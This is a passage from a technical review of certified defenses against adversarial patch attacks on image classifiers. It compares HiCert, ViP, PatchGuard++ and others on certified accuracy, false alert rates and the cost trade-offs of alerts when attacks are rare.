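| Adapted Minority Reports, no fine-tuning | 80.6% | 56.0%† | 56.0% | 30.5%† |
| Adapted Minority Reports, fine-tuned | 75.5% | 56.3%† | 56.3% | 25.4%† |
| PatchCensor, no fine-tuning | 81.8% | 67.2%† | 67.2% | 17.8%† |
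| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 69.4%† | 69.4% | 16.1%† |
| Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks, low τ | 84.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 12.4%† |
| ViP with DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4%† | 71.4% | 12.8%† |
| ViP with MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 10.9%† |
| CrossCert | 81.8% | at least 39.5%† | 63.2% | at most 52%† |

PatchCensor has two rows because its main table mixes the results with and without fine-tuning.

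CrossCert needs a range because a certified photograph can raise an alert even when it is clean. This happens if no patch can change PatchCleanser's label but the vote gives a different label. Certified accuracy is therefore not a lower limit for N here, although it is in the other rows. The unwavering certificates provide a lower limit instead, because they also cover the photograph with no patch.

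The true rate for CrossCert is probably at least 14%. A photograph gets a correct label and no alert only if both defenses are right, and Li and colleagues report clean accuracies of around 70% for similar voting defenses. If CrossCert's vote is about as accurate, N cannot be much above 70%.

The defenses in the table with the highest certified accuracy are also among those with the fewest false alerts. PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5 also has few false alerts, but it has the lowest certified accuracy.

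### Base model gains and agreement gains

Certified accuracy is the product of two factors, the accuracy of the base model and the share of correctly labeled photographs that earn a certificate:

C = A × r, where r = C/A

Under the strict agreement rule, r equals 1 − F and measures how often the masked predictions agree on the correct label.

The difference in certified accuracy between an earlier defense (0) and a later one (1) then splits into two parts:

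C₁ − C₀ = (A₁ − A₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2 + (r₁ − r₀) × (A₀ + A₁)/2

From PatchCensor without fine-tuning to ViP with DeiT, the more accurate base model added about 0.1 points of certified accuracy (0.1 × 0.847), and better agreement added about 4.1 points (0.050 × 81.9).

| Step | Change in C | From base model accuracy | From agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ (strictest) to ScaleCert | +5.6 | +8.5 | −2.9 |
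| ScaleCert to PatchCensor (no fine-tuning) | +11.8 | +6.1 | +5.7 |
| PatchCensor to ViP with DeiT | +4.2 | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| ViP with DeiT to ViP with MAE | +3.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Total | +24.8 | +16.3 | +8.5 |

Counting from the better-known 39.0% for PatchGuard++ would add 10.8 points to the rise, all from the stricter alert rule. Exactly how the rise divides between causes depends on which defenses one chooses as steps, but the order is clear. Early progress came mainly from replacing a weak network, and later progress mainly from networks that classify masked images more accurately.

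The first kind of gain came from better defense methods, not just from progress in image classification. ResNet-50 was already several years old when Xiang and Mittal published PatchGuard++, but their method could not use it. The later defenses reached higher accuracy because they could mask an ordinary network with a manageable amount of computation.

Zhou and colleagues reran several defenses on the same base model for HiCert, which allows a more direct test. With MAE, PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5 certifies 61.4% of ImageNet photographs instead of 39.0%. The false alert rate also rises, from 3.3% to 5.6%, so part of the gain comes from more frequent alerts. At τ = 0.6, the false alert rate is 3.1%, close to the original, and certified accuracy is 57.0%. A fair estimate of the improvement is therefore 18 points, about 13 from base model accuracy and 5 from agreement.

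Between modern networks, by contrast, higher raw clean accuracy explains little of the difference in certified accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' results for the strict agreement rule, MAE certifies 69.3% of photographs and ResNet-50 certifies 55.9%. By the same calculation, only 1.6 points of this 13.4-point difference come from higher raw clean accuracy.

The ResNet-50 result is also a check on earlier work. In three sets of experiments, ResNet-50 had raw clean accuracies between 80.4% and 80.7% and certified accuracies between 55.9% and 56.3%.

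Certified accuracy depends on the masks as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues also give their 69.3% as the result for ViP and PatchCensor, because all three defenses follow the same rule. But when they ran ViP's own code for the CrossCert paper, also with MAE, ViP certified 74.0%. The base models differ by only 0.3 points in raw clean accuracy. For HiCert, Zhou and colleagues used PatchCleanser's masks, which are 64 pixels wide and hide 8.2% of the photograph, while ViP's are 48 pixels wide and hide 4.6%. ViP also drops the hidden blocks from the input altogether, which may suit MAE better because MAE's pretraining drops them too. So 69.3% understates what ViP can do, and comparing a new defense with that figure favors the new defense unless ViP's masks would help it equally.

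Saxena and colleagues achieved the largest agreement gain, raising certified recovery accuracy on road signs from 4.8% to 60.0%. Their training lowered the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 97.9%. Their smaller network's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while its certified accuracy rose by 51.8 points.

### After ViP

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still treated ViP's 74.6% as the best earlier result for certified detection on ImageNet. In November of that year, Lyu and colleagues published a higher certified accuracy, 75.5%, for CertMask. CertMask is a recovery defense, so its figure does not belong in the same ranking as ViP's. If CertMask's guarantee holds, it is stronger than ViP's and covers slightly more photographs.

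CertMask calls for some caution because it uses only one round of masking. Suppose the model predicts "turtle" under the masks over the top left corner of a photograph and "terrapin" under all the others. The photograph may show a turtle, with a patch in the top left corner that controls the prediction under every mask that doesn't hide it. Or it may show a terrapin with a patch in the bottom right corner, if the attacker has forced "turtle" under the top left masks and left the other labels unchanged. No rule based only on these labels can be right in both cases. PatchCleanser uses second masks to tell them apart. CertMask's guarantee must therefore depend on a further condition besides correct labels under single masks.

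For detection with the strict agreement rule, most of the remaining room for improvement is in the base model. ViP fails to certify 25.4% of ImageNet photographs. The base model misclassifies 16.3% of all photographs even without a mask, and it classifies the other 9.1% correctly but its masked predictions disagree. Even with perfect agreement, certified accuracy could not exceed 83.7%. HiCert comes close to the corresponding limit for its own base model, but only by certifying photographs on which the masked predictions disagree.

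## Certifying more images by raising more alerts

After the attack on the mud turtle photograph, all 122 predictions were "terrapin". A defense that compares only labels cannot tell the attacked photograph from a clean one of a terrapin. To catch the attack, it would have to raise an alert when all the labels agree, and since it already raises one when they disagree, it would alert on every image. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a defense needs evidence besides the labels. Their defense, HiCert, also checks how confident the base model is under each mask. They described it in a technical report in December 2025, and IEEE Transactions on Reliability published the journal version, *HiCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

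HiCert certifies more ImageNet photographs than any earlier detection defense. Many of them raise an alert even when they are clean.

### The rule and the certificate

PatchGuard++ ignores masked predictions with low confidence. HiCert does the opposite and treats each of them as a reason for an alert. It runs the base model on the whole image and once for each mask, and raises an alert in either of two situations:

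- A masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image.
- A masked prediction agrees with the prediction on the whole image, but its confidence is below τ.

An image therefore passes without an alert only if every masked prediction agrees and has a confidence of at least τ.

To certify a test image, HiCert looks only at the masked predictions that miss the true label. If all of them have confidence below τ, the image earns a certificate. If there are none, it earns one automatically. In symbols, let f(M) be the label under mask M and c(M) its confidence, and let y be the true label. The condition is

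c(M) < τ for every mask M with f(M) ≠ y

Suppose τ is 0.8 and all 53 "terrapin" predictions on the clean turtle photograph have a confidence of 0.6 or lower. The strict agreement rule cannot certify this photograph because some masked predictions are wrong, but HiCert can because every wrong prediction has a confidence below τ.

The extra check adds almost no computing time. The base model produces a confidence with every label, so HiCert needs the same masks and the same number of runs as the strict agreement rule.

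### The proof by cases

A patch on a certified image with true label y may make the base model output a wrong label z when no mask is applied. Some mask in the covering set hides the entire patch. Under that mask, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the base model gives both the same label with the same confidence.

1. If it is right, it equals y. Since z is not y, this masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image, and HiCert raises an alert. This is the proof for the strict agreement rule again.
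2. If it is wrong, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ. There are two possibilities:
   - The label is not z. Then it differs from the prediction on the whole image, and HiCert raises an alert.
   - The label is z. Then it agrees with the prediction on the whole image, but with confidence below τ, and HiCert raises an alert for that reason.

So every wrong label triggers an alert. In the turtle example, the attacker can push all the other predictions to "terrapin" with near certainty. But when the mask covers the patch, the model still predicts "terrapin" with a confidence of 0.6 or less, and the attacker cannot raise that confidence.

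The argument in the second case would work for any property that the certificate requires of every wrong masked prediction and the alert rule checks for, because the attacker cannot change anything about the prediction that hides the patch. Low confidence is a good choice because it is common among wrong predictions and less common among right ones. Zhou and colleagues examined 5,000 random ImageNet photographs. When some masked predictions were wrong, the confidence of the most confident wrong one could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, without a sharp peak. Even the least confident prediction usually had fairly high confidence when all of them were right. They also tried the reverse rule, which accepts wrong predictions only if their confidence is above τ. It needed a low τ to certify most of the photographs with wrong masked predictions, and at a low τ it would raise an alert on nearly every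 clean image.

The proof fails if a wrong masked prediction has high confidence. Zhou and colleagues found two kinds of photographs that HiCert could not certify even at τ = 0.9. In some, a mask hides the one detail that identifies the object. Others contain two objects, such as a photograph labeled "flagpole" that also shows a church. When a mask hides the flag, the base model predicts "church" with 96% confidence. An attacker could put a patch over the flag and try to make every other prediction a confident "church", which would leave HiCert nothing to detect.

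The proof never uses the base model's label for the clean image, so it also covers misclassified images. The attacker's patch could exactly copy the pixels it covers, so a certified image with a wrong label must raise an alert even when unaltered. Zhou and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out certified, misclassified photographs that pass without an alert. They found none, but attribute this to how rarely the masked predictions strongly support the true label on such photographs.

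### Results on ImageNet

The experiments use the MAE base model with 36 masks and a 2% patch. Raw clean accuracy is 82.5% at every threshold. Under the strict agreement rule, with the same model and masks, certified accuracy and alert-free clean accuracy are both 69.3%, and the false alert rate is 16.0%. The third column below is calculated from N = A(1 − F).

| τ | Certified accuracy (C) | Alert-free clean accuracy (N) | False alert rate (F) |
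|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 30.9% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

Moving from the strict agreement rule to HiCert at τ = 0.5 adds the fewest false alerts per new certificate. Certified accuracy rises by 8.6 points and alert-free clean accuracy falls by 7.9, or about one new false alert for each new certificate. Between τ = 0.7 and 0.8, there are about eleven new false alerts for each new certificate. Between 0.8 and 0.9, certified accuracy rises by 0.4 points and alert-free clean accuracy falls by 28.7, or roughly seventy new false alerts for each new certificate.

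At τ = 0, no prediction counts as unsure and HiCert is the same as the strict agreement rule. At τ = 1, every prediction counts as unsure and HiCert becomes the detector that always alerts.

Under harder conditions, HiCert keeps most of its certificates but raises more false alerts. Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack that cover 1% of the photograph in total, apparently at τ = 0.8.

| Attack | Certified accuracy | False alert rate |
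|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any shape | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Two squares | 80.2% | 61.2% |

They call this "a modest increase in false alerts", but a rise of 14 points seems more than modest. They also reduced the number of masks from 36 to four, which cuts the time per photograph from 155 to 20 milliseconds. Each mask then has to hide about a third of the photograph, yet the share of certified photographs hardly changes. The false alert rate rises by about five points. Larger masks make more predictions wrong or unsure, but under HiCert a photograph loses its certificate only when a prediction is both wrong and confident.

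### From 9.1 points to 0.1

Zhou and colleagues report that on ImageNet, HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 points, for Li and colleagues' defense ViP, to 0.1. The arithmetic is correct. ViP has 83.7% raw clean accuracy and 74.6% certified accuracy, and HiCert at τ = 0.9 has 82.5% and 82.4%.

However, HiCert's 0.1-point gap counts only the missing certificates, while ViP's 9.1-point gap also counts the false alerts, because ViP follows the strict agreement rule and so C = N.

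| Defense | Correct label but no certificate (A − C) | Correct label but an alert (A − N) |
|---|---|---|
| ViP | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Strict agreement rule, same model and masks as HiCert | 13.2 points | 13.2 points |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 4.6 points | 21.1 points |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 0.5 points | 40.1 points |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 0.1 points | 68.8 points |

The headline result understates HiCert's improvement in one respect. When both rules use the same model and masks, HiCert reduces the gap from 13.2 points rather than from 9.1.

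But a small gap is easy to achieve if false alerts don't matter, since a detector that always alerts has no gap. The result at τ = 0.5 is less striking but probably more useful. It removes about two thirds of the gap and raises the false alert rate from 16.0% to 25.6%.

HiCert certifies every correctly labeled image that raises no alert. McCoyd and colleagues' definition of certified accuracy leaves out clean images that raise an alert, so under that definition HiCert's certified accuracy would equal its alert-free clean accuracy. It would be 61.4% at τ = 0.5 and 13.7% at τ = 0.9, compared with 69.3% for the strict agreement rule.

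### The mirror image of PatchGuard++

Zhou and colleagues also ran PatchGuard++, the defense by Xiang and Mittal, with the same base model and masks. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of photographs and labels 42.4% correctly without raising an alert. These two percentages are reversed for PatchGuard++, and the two defenses' results are swapped in the same way at every other threshold.

Dividing the correctly labeled photographs into four groups by their masked predictions shows why. A prediction is unsure if its confidence is below τ and confident otherwise. The shares are for τ = 0.8 and are calculated out of all photographs, including the 17.5% that the base model misclassifies.

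| Masked predictions | Share | Strict agreement rule | HiCert | PatchGuard++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right, all confident | 42.4% | certificate, no alert | certificate, no alert | certificate, no alert |
| All right, some unsure | 26.9% | certificate, no alert | certificate, alert | no certificate, no alert |
| Some wrong, but every wrong one unsure | 12.7% | no certificate, alert | certificate, alert | no certificate, no alert |
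| Some wrong and confident | 0.5% | no certificate, alert | no certificate, alert | no certificate, alert |

HiCert and PatchGuard++ differ only on the two middle groups, which make up 39.6% of all photographs. In these groups, at least one masked prediction has low confidence, and no wrong one has high confidence. HiCert gives all of these photographs a certificate and an alert, while PatchGuard++ gives them neither. Adding 39.6% to 42.4% gives 82.0%, which is both HiCert's certified accuracy and PatchGuard++'s alert-free clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues note that the two defenses make opposite decisions about the same photographs.

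In the middle groups, the strict agreement rule certifies a photograph without raising an alert if all the masked predictions are right, which is the best possible result. If some are wrong, it raises an alert without certifying the photograph, which is the worst. HiCert certifies all the photographs in these groups and raises an alert on each, while PatchGuard++ does neither.

HiCert gives new certificates to the 12.7% of photographs that already raised an alert under the strict agreement rule. Its new alerts fall on a different 26.9%, which already had certificates. Those photographs gain nothing from the alerts, but HiCert has to raise them because a clean photograph with one unsure prediction looks the same as an attacked one in which the unsure prediction is the only trace of the patch.

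Reporting only the clean accuracy lost to false alerts would also make PatchGuard++ look impressive. At τ = 0.9, the loss is only 0.1 points, from 82.5% to 82.4%, but certified accuracy is 13.7%.

The mirror relation also gives HiCert's false alert rates on two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and the GTSRB road signs. Zhou and colleagues list certified accuracies for both defenses on these datasets. PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy is also HiCert's alert-free clean accuracy, from which the false alert rate follows.

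| Dataset | A | C / F at τ = 0.5 | C / F at τ = 0.8 | C / F at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.5% | 77.9% / 26% | 82.0% / 49% | 82.4% / 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 81.2% / 23% | 88.4% / 42% | 89.9% / 79% |
| GTSRB | 97.5% | 80.7% / 29% | 91.7% / 45% | 96.6% / 59% |

On road signs, the number of certificates keeps rising as τ increases to 0.9, where HiCert certifies nearly every sign that the base model classifies correctly. It also raises an alert on three in five of those signs when they are clean.

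The base model makes a large difference. With τ = 0.8 and patches 16 pixels wide, the same method gives these results on ImageNet.

| Base model | C, strict agreement rule | C, HiCert | F, strict agreement rule | F, HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 71.7% | 82.1% | 13% | 45% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 68.9% | 78.1% | 16% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 76.7% | 24% | 36% |

With the ordinary vision transformer, HiCert gains almost as many certificates as with MAE but adds only about a quarter as many false alerts. MAE's correct predictions are probably less confident, so more of them fall below 0.8. The 48.6% false alert rate in the main experiment therefore depends on MAE as well as HiCert, and a threshold that suits one base model may work poorly for another.

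### The case for accepting the alerts

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems should tolerate the alerts, because their concern is what reaches the rest of the system without a warning. Their checkpoint would screen items as well as faces. They found an ImageNet photograph of a revolver for which earlier defenses could not guarantee that an attack would raise an alert, so a patch might make the system classify it as a tin-opener unnoticed. At a checkpoint, a needless inspection is far less serious than a missed weapon.

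They also anticipate the objection that HiCert simply raises alerts indiscriminately. They reply that at τ = 0.8 it still leaves 61.2% of the photographs that the strict agreement rule certifies free of alerts, and passes only about a sixth as many wrong labels. The labels that do pass are more reliable, as the figures for clean ImageNet photographs show. (The false silent ratio covers only misclassified photographs, and the certified ratio covers all of them.)

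| Defense | Silent accuracy | False silent ratio | Total alert rate | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement rule | 91.3% | 37.9% | 24.1% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 94.3% | 21.3% | 34.9% | 81.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 95.5% | 15.5% | 40.3% | 86.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 96.6% | 10.3% | 46.7% | 90.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 97.5% | 6.1% | 56.5% | 93.8% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 86.1% | 97.5% |

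Out of 1,000 clean photographs, the strict agreement rule lets 759 through without an alert, 66 of them with a wrong label. HiCert at τ = 0.8 lets 435 through, 11 of them with a wrong label. HiCert therefore raises alerts on 55 more wrongly labelled photographs and 269 more correctly labelled ones.

The mirror relation does not extend to misclassified photographs, and this counts in HiCert's favor. At τ = 0.8, PatchGuard++ raises no alert on 98.3% of them, so its silent accuracy is 82.7%, barely better than that of the undefended base model.

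The best argument for HiCert is its certified ratio. If an attacker patched every photograph, the strict agreement rule could miss a wrong label on up to 30.7% of them, compared with up to 6.2% for HiCert at τ = 0.8. If the attacker patched half of the photographs, at least 85% of the labels HiCert let through without an alert would be correct, compared with 65% for the strict agreement rule. HiCert also did better than both rivals when Zhou and colleagues tried real attacks.

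Like the other detection defenses, HiCert gives no guarantee for an individual incoming image, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on MRCert.

Zhou and colleagues treat silent accuracy, the false silent ratio and the false alert rate as secondary metrics. They argue that alerts on clean images cannot represent how a defense behaves on all possible inputs, which include attacked images that nobody can list in full. This is a good reason to report certificates as well, but it only weakly supports ranking false alerts below them. Most images a deployed system receives are probably clean, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own scenario needs a high share of images with a correct label and no alert.

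They suggest that a camera might reduce the burden by taking several pictures in quick succession before the system decides, since very similar images of the same kind of object often differ in whether they raise an alert. But if the system accepted the object as soon as one picture passed, an attacker would also get several chances.

They recommend a high threshold, such as 0.8, for safety-critical uses and a lower one for users who want fewer false alerts. They also warn that the false alert rate rises sharply above 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 stops another nine wrong labels per 1,000 clean photographs, but also another 287 right ones.

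## Do false alerts undermine the reported gains?

At τ = 0.9, HiCert raises an alert on 86.1% of clean ImageNet photographs. Hardly anyone would put up with that, and a critic could extend the complaint to certified detection in general:

1. Defenses reach their highest certified accuracies at settings that raise alerts on many clean images.
2. Every alert costs something, such as a check by a person, a handover to the driver or a lost prediction.
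3. Attacks are rare, so almost all alerts are false.
4. At settings with few alerts, detection loses much of its advantage over certified recovery, which never raises an alert.

If all this is true, higher certified accuracy has little practical use. The critic has good support for the claim that attacks are rare, but weaker support for the claim about where the gains came from.

### Which gains came from extra alerts

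All of HiCert's new certificates come from a rule that raises more alerts, so false alerts are a fair objection to its reported gains, but mostly not to the earlier gains on ImageNet. Under the strict agreement rule, false alerts lower certified accuracy. From PatchGuard++ at its strictest setting to ViP, certified accuracy rose by almost 25 points while the false alert rate roughly halved.

The critic is right about comparisons between different alert rules. PatchGuard++ gains 10.8 points just by counting every masked prediction, but this also gives users more alerts.

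### What an alert costs

How much of a burden an alert adds depends on what would happen without the defense. A car with no patch detector never hands over control because of a suspected patch, so every handover the detector triggers is an extra burden. The fine-tuned PatchCensor raises an alert on 28.8% of clean road signs, so a drive past 50 clean signs would bring about 14 alerts.

At the checkpoint that Zhou and colleagues describe, guards already inspect everyone, and the defense lets them relax their scrutiny of people and items that raise no alert. A false alert therefore only leads to an inspection that would have happened anyway. At a total alert rate of 24.1%, the strict agreement rule would spare the guards about three quarters of their inspections.

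False alerts can also do less harm when a second stage checks them. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a defense for the cameras of self-driving cars. Its first stage flags suspicious video frames, and its second stage looks for the patch and masks it. If the first stage flags a clean frame by mistake, the second may find nothing suspicious and leave the frame unchanged.

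However, if an automatic fallback replaces the alert with a label, the system is only as safe as the fallback. PatchCleanser applies a second mask to resolve every disagreement without an alert, but the share of ImageNet photographs it certifies is 12 percentage points lower than for detection with the same model and masks. A fallback that needs no label avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that a car could perform "a conservative operation" when the model is unsure, and slowing down is safe for most road signs.

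### Rare attacks

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the argument from rarity about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives from the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives.

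The same calculation works for patches. Let a be the share of images that carry an attack, d the share of attacks that trigger an alert and T the total alert rate on clean images. The share of alerts that come from real attacks is then

ad / (ad + (1 − a)T)

Suppose one image in 10,000 carries a patch and the defense has a total alert rate, T, of 24.1%. Out of 10,000 images, about 2,410 raise an alert, and at most one of those is an attack. An alert therefore raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 1 in 2,400, a factor of four. When attacks are rare, this factor cannot exceed 1/T, so each alert from a defense that alerts often is weak evidence of an attack.

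The next table varies both rates and treats every attack as triggering an alert, which makes the defenses look better than they are, especially PatchGuard++. All four settings come from Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet tests with the same base model and masks.

| Setting | Total alert rate | 1 attack in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 11% | 56% | 93% |
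| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 8.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% | 58% |
| Strict agreement rule | 24.1% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 32% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 56.5% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 16% |

The last four columns give the share of alerts that come from real attacks. If one in 10,000 photographs is attacked, half the alerts can be real only if the total alert rate is no higher than 0.01%. The lowest rate in these tests is about 0.2%, for PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.9, a setting at which it certifies few photographs.

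Using a detector without a certificate does not solve the problem either. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) describes an uncertified detector that copies the suspicious part of an image into two other images and raises an alert if both get the same label as the original. It caught about 96% of the attacks in its tests and raised false alerts on 3.3% of clean images, far fewer than the strict agreement rule. But if one image in 10,000 is attacked, that rate still produces about 330 false alerts for each attack.

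The weak point of this premise is its attack rate of one in 10,000, which is an illustration. The true rate surely differs between a country road and a checkpoint that smugglers try to get through. If the rate were one in ten, nearly a third of the strict agreement rule's alerts would be real.

### How people respond

In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson asks how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. He found no experiments on intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. These seem to show that most operators have lost all trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

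This evidence is second-hand and doesn't come from image classification, but it suggests a problem that the usual metrics don't measure. Certified detection only guarantees an alert, which doesn't help if guards ignore it. If they ignored half of all alerts, the strict agreement rule would protect at least 35% of photographs instead of 69%, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 would protect 47% instead of 94%. In practice, guards would probably ignore a larger share of HiCert's alerts, since it raises more than twice as many.

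*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. A camera that films continuously could also wait before alerting anyone.

### Video

Successive video frames show almost the same scene and tend to trigger alerts together, so it makes more sense to count false alerts by object than by frame. If a road sign stays in view for 90 frames and the defense raises an alert on all of them or none, a false alert rate of 24.1% means the driver gets one long alert for about a quarter of the signs. If each frame were counted separately, a camera that records 108,000 frames an hour (30 a second) would produce about 26,000 alerts in that hour.

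Axelsson groups his data similarly, treating ten log entries as one event. Grouping reduces interruptions but hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, because it also merges the alerts on a patched object into one.

If each frame instead raised an alert independently of the others, almost every clean sign would cause at least one alert in 90 frames, but the average would be only 22 alerts per sign. The system could then wait until half the frames had raised an alert, a level that a clean sign would almost never reach. Real video lies somewhere between this case and the one where all frames of a sign raise alerts together, and waiting helps less the more the alerts coincide. Waiting also weakens the guarantee, because the attacker no longer has to get a wrong label past the defense on every frame, only on more than half of them.

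Xiang and colleagues suggest running their defense on only some of the frames to save time. Doing this with a detector would also reduce the number of alerts, but not the share of checked frames that cause one.

### When a stricter rule pays

A missed attack may cost far more than a check, and this is the best reply to the argument from rarity. A simple formula shows how much more it has to cost. Let c be the cost of one alert, L the cost of a missed attack and M the share of attacks that could produce a wrong label without an alert. When attacks are rare, the expected cost per image is about

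K = Tc + aML

Suppose a stricter rule raises the total alert rate from T₁ to T₂ and lowers the share of missed attacks from M₁ to M₂. The two rules cost the same when

a = (T₂ − T₁) / (M₁ − M₂) × c/L

and the stricter rule is cheaper at any higher attack rate.

The table gives T and M for ImageNet and a 2% patch. M is the worst case, in which the attacker succeeds on every image without a certificate. PatchCleanser's figures come from a slightly more accurate base model than the others do.

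| Policy | Total alert rate (T) | Attacks that may succeed (M) | Clean images with a wrong label and no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 100% | 17.5% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 8.0% | 38.6% | 14.1% |
| Strict agreement rule | 24.1% | 30.7% | 6.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 56.5% | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 86.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| PatchCleanser (recovery) | 0% | 37.9% | 16.1% |
| A person checks every image | 100% | 0% | 0% |

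Moving from the strict agreement rule to HiCert at τ = 0.8 raises the alert rate by 32.4 percentage points and lowers the missed-attack rate by 24.5 points. The break-even attack rate is therefore 0.324/0.245 = 1.32 times c/L, where c is the cost of checking an alert and L is the loss from a missed attack. If a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 checks, HiCert has the lower expected cost when more than one image in 760 carries an attack. The same calculation gives the break-even rates for two other steps.

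| A missed attack costs | No defense to strict agreement rule | Strict agreement rule to HiCert, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.8 to τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checks | 1 in 290 | 1 in 76 | 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 checks | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 125 |
| 10,000 checks | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 1,250 |

At one attack in 10,000, HiCert at τ = 0.8 is better than the strict agreement rule if missing an attack is worse than having to make about 13,200 checks. If a check takes a guard ten seconds, 13,200 checks take about 37 hours, and missing a revolver is surely worse than that.

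The harm done by missed attacks can justify HiCert's alerts only within a limited range, because the same reasoning soon favors checking everyone. By the formula, checking everyone becomes better than HiCert at τ = 0.8 once a missed attack is considered as bad as about 70,000 checks, or 195 hours of work. If a checkpoint's operators consider a single missed weapon worse than that, they should check everyone, at least if their guards are as reliable as the formula assumes.

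The formula also assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. An attacker who knows the base model and the masks can look for an uncertified object, and M then rises toward 100% for every policy except checking everything. HiCert still helps against such an attacker because it leaves fewer uncertified objects.

### Detection against recovery

The formula supports the critic's fourth premise. PatchCleanser raises no alerts and, by this measure, leaves slightly fewer attacks uncovered than PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5. This agrees with the direct comparison at equal clean accuracy, where detection had no clear lead.

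The strict agreement rule does worse than its certified accuracy suggests, because it never has the lowest expected cost in this comparison. Its expected cost is lower than PatchCleanser's only when aL, the expected loss from an attack that always succeeds, exceeds 3.3 times the cost of a check. HiCert at τ = 0.8 has a lower expected cost than both PatchCleanser and the strict agreement rule once aL exceeds 1.8 times the cost of a check.

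ViP follows the same rule but has higher certified accuracy, so it might still be worth using. Its published figures aren't enough to tell, because they only place its total alert rate between 9.1% and 25.4%. Near the lower end, ViP would be the cheapest policy over a wide range of attack rates, but at the upper end it never would be.

### If nobody attacks

So far, the formula counts every alert on a clean image as a pure loss. But alerts fall more often on images that the base model gets wrong, so they also work as a reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. To include this, let E be the share of clean images with a wrong label and no alert, as in the last column of the policy table, and let w be the cost of such an error:

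K = Tc + Ew + aML

On ImageNet, the strict agreement rule lowers E from 17.5% to 6.6% and catches one wrong label for every 2.2 alerts. A person who checked photographs at random would need 5.7 checks to find one. Even if nobody ever attacks, the strict agreement rule is better than no defense if avoiding an accidental error is worth more than 2.2 checks, and better than PatchCleanser if it is worth more than about 2.5.

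This reply is much weaker when the base model is accurate. In Huang and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned PatchCensor raises about seven alerts for each wrong label it catches on CIFAR-10 and about 14 on road signs. A sticker on a road sign is the usual example of a dangerous patch, yet most alerts on road signs don't catch an accidental error.

The reply is also weaker than it seems. If one image in 10,000 is attacked, the strict agreement rule catches about 1,090 accidental errors on ImageNet and at most one attack. With attacks this rare, the certificate is worth its drawbacks only if an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an accidental one. That is plausible for face recognition at a checkpoint, where the attacker chooses who gets through.

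Huang and colleagues mention another benefit, which the test results don't measure. The proof covers anything that fits inside the patch, including a blurred spot on the lens or an unfamiliar object in front of the sign. These are probably more common than attacks, and an alert about a dirty lens is useful even without an attack.

False alerts do not cancel the gains up to ViP, because most of those gains came with fewer alerts. HiCert's gains outweigh its false alerts only if alerts take little effort to check and attacks are either frequent or very harmful.

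### The figures a reader needs

A reader can judge most of these trade-offs from six figures: raw clean accuracy (A), alert-free clean accuracy (N), certified accuracy (C), patch size, confidence threshold and total alert rate. Omitting any of them can hide a serious weakness.

| Missing figure | What a reader could overlook |
|---|---|
| Raw clean accuracy | Fine-tuning lowers the false alert rate of the adapted Minority Reports from 30.5% to 25.4%, but mainly because the base model's accuracy falls from 80.6% to 75.5%. |
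| Alert-free clean accuracy | HiCert at τ = 0.9 looks almost perfect, with A = 82.5% and C = 82.4%, but only 13.7% of clean photographs get a correct label and no alert. |
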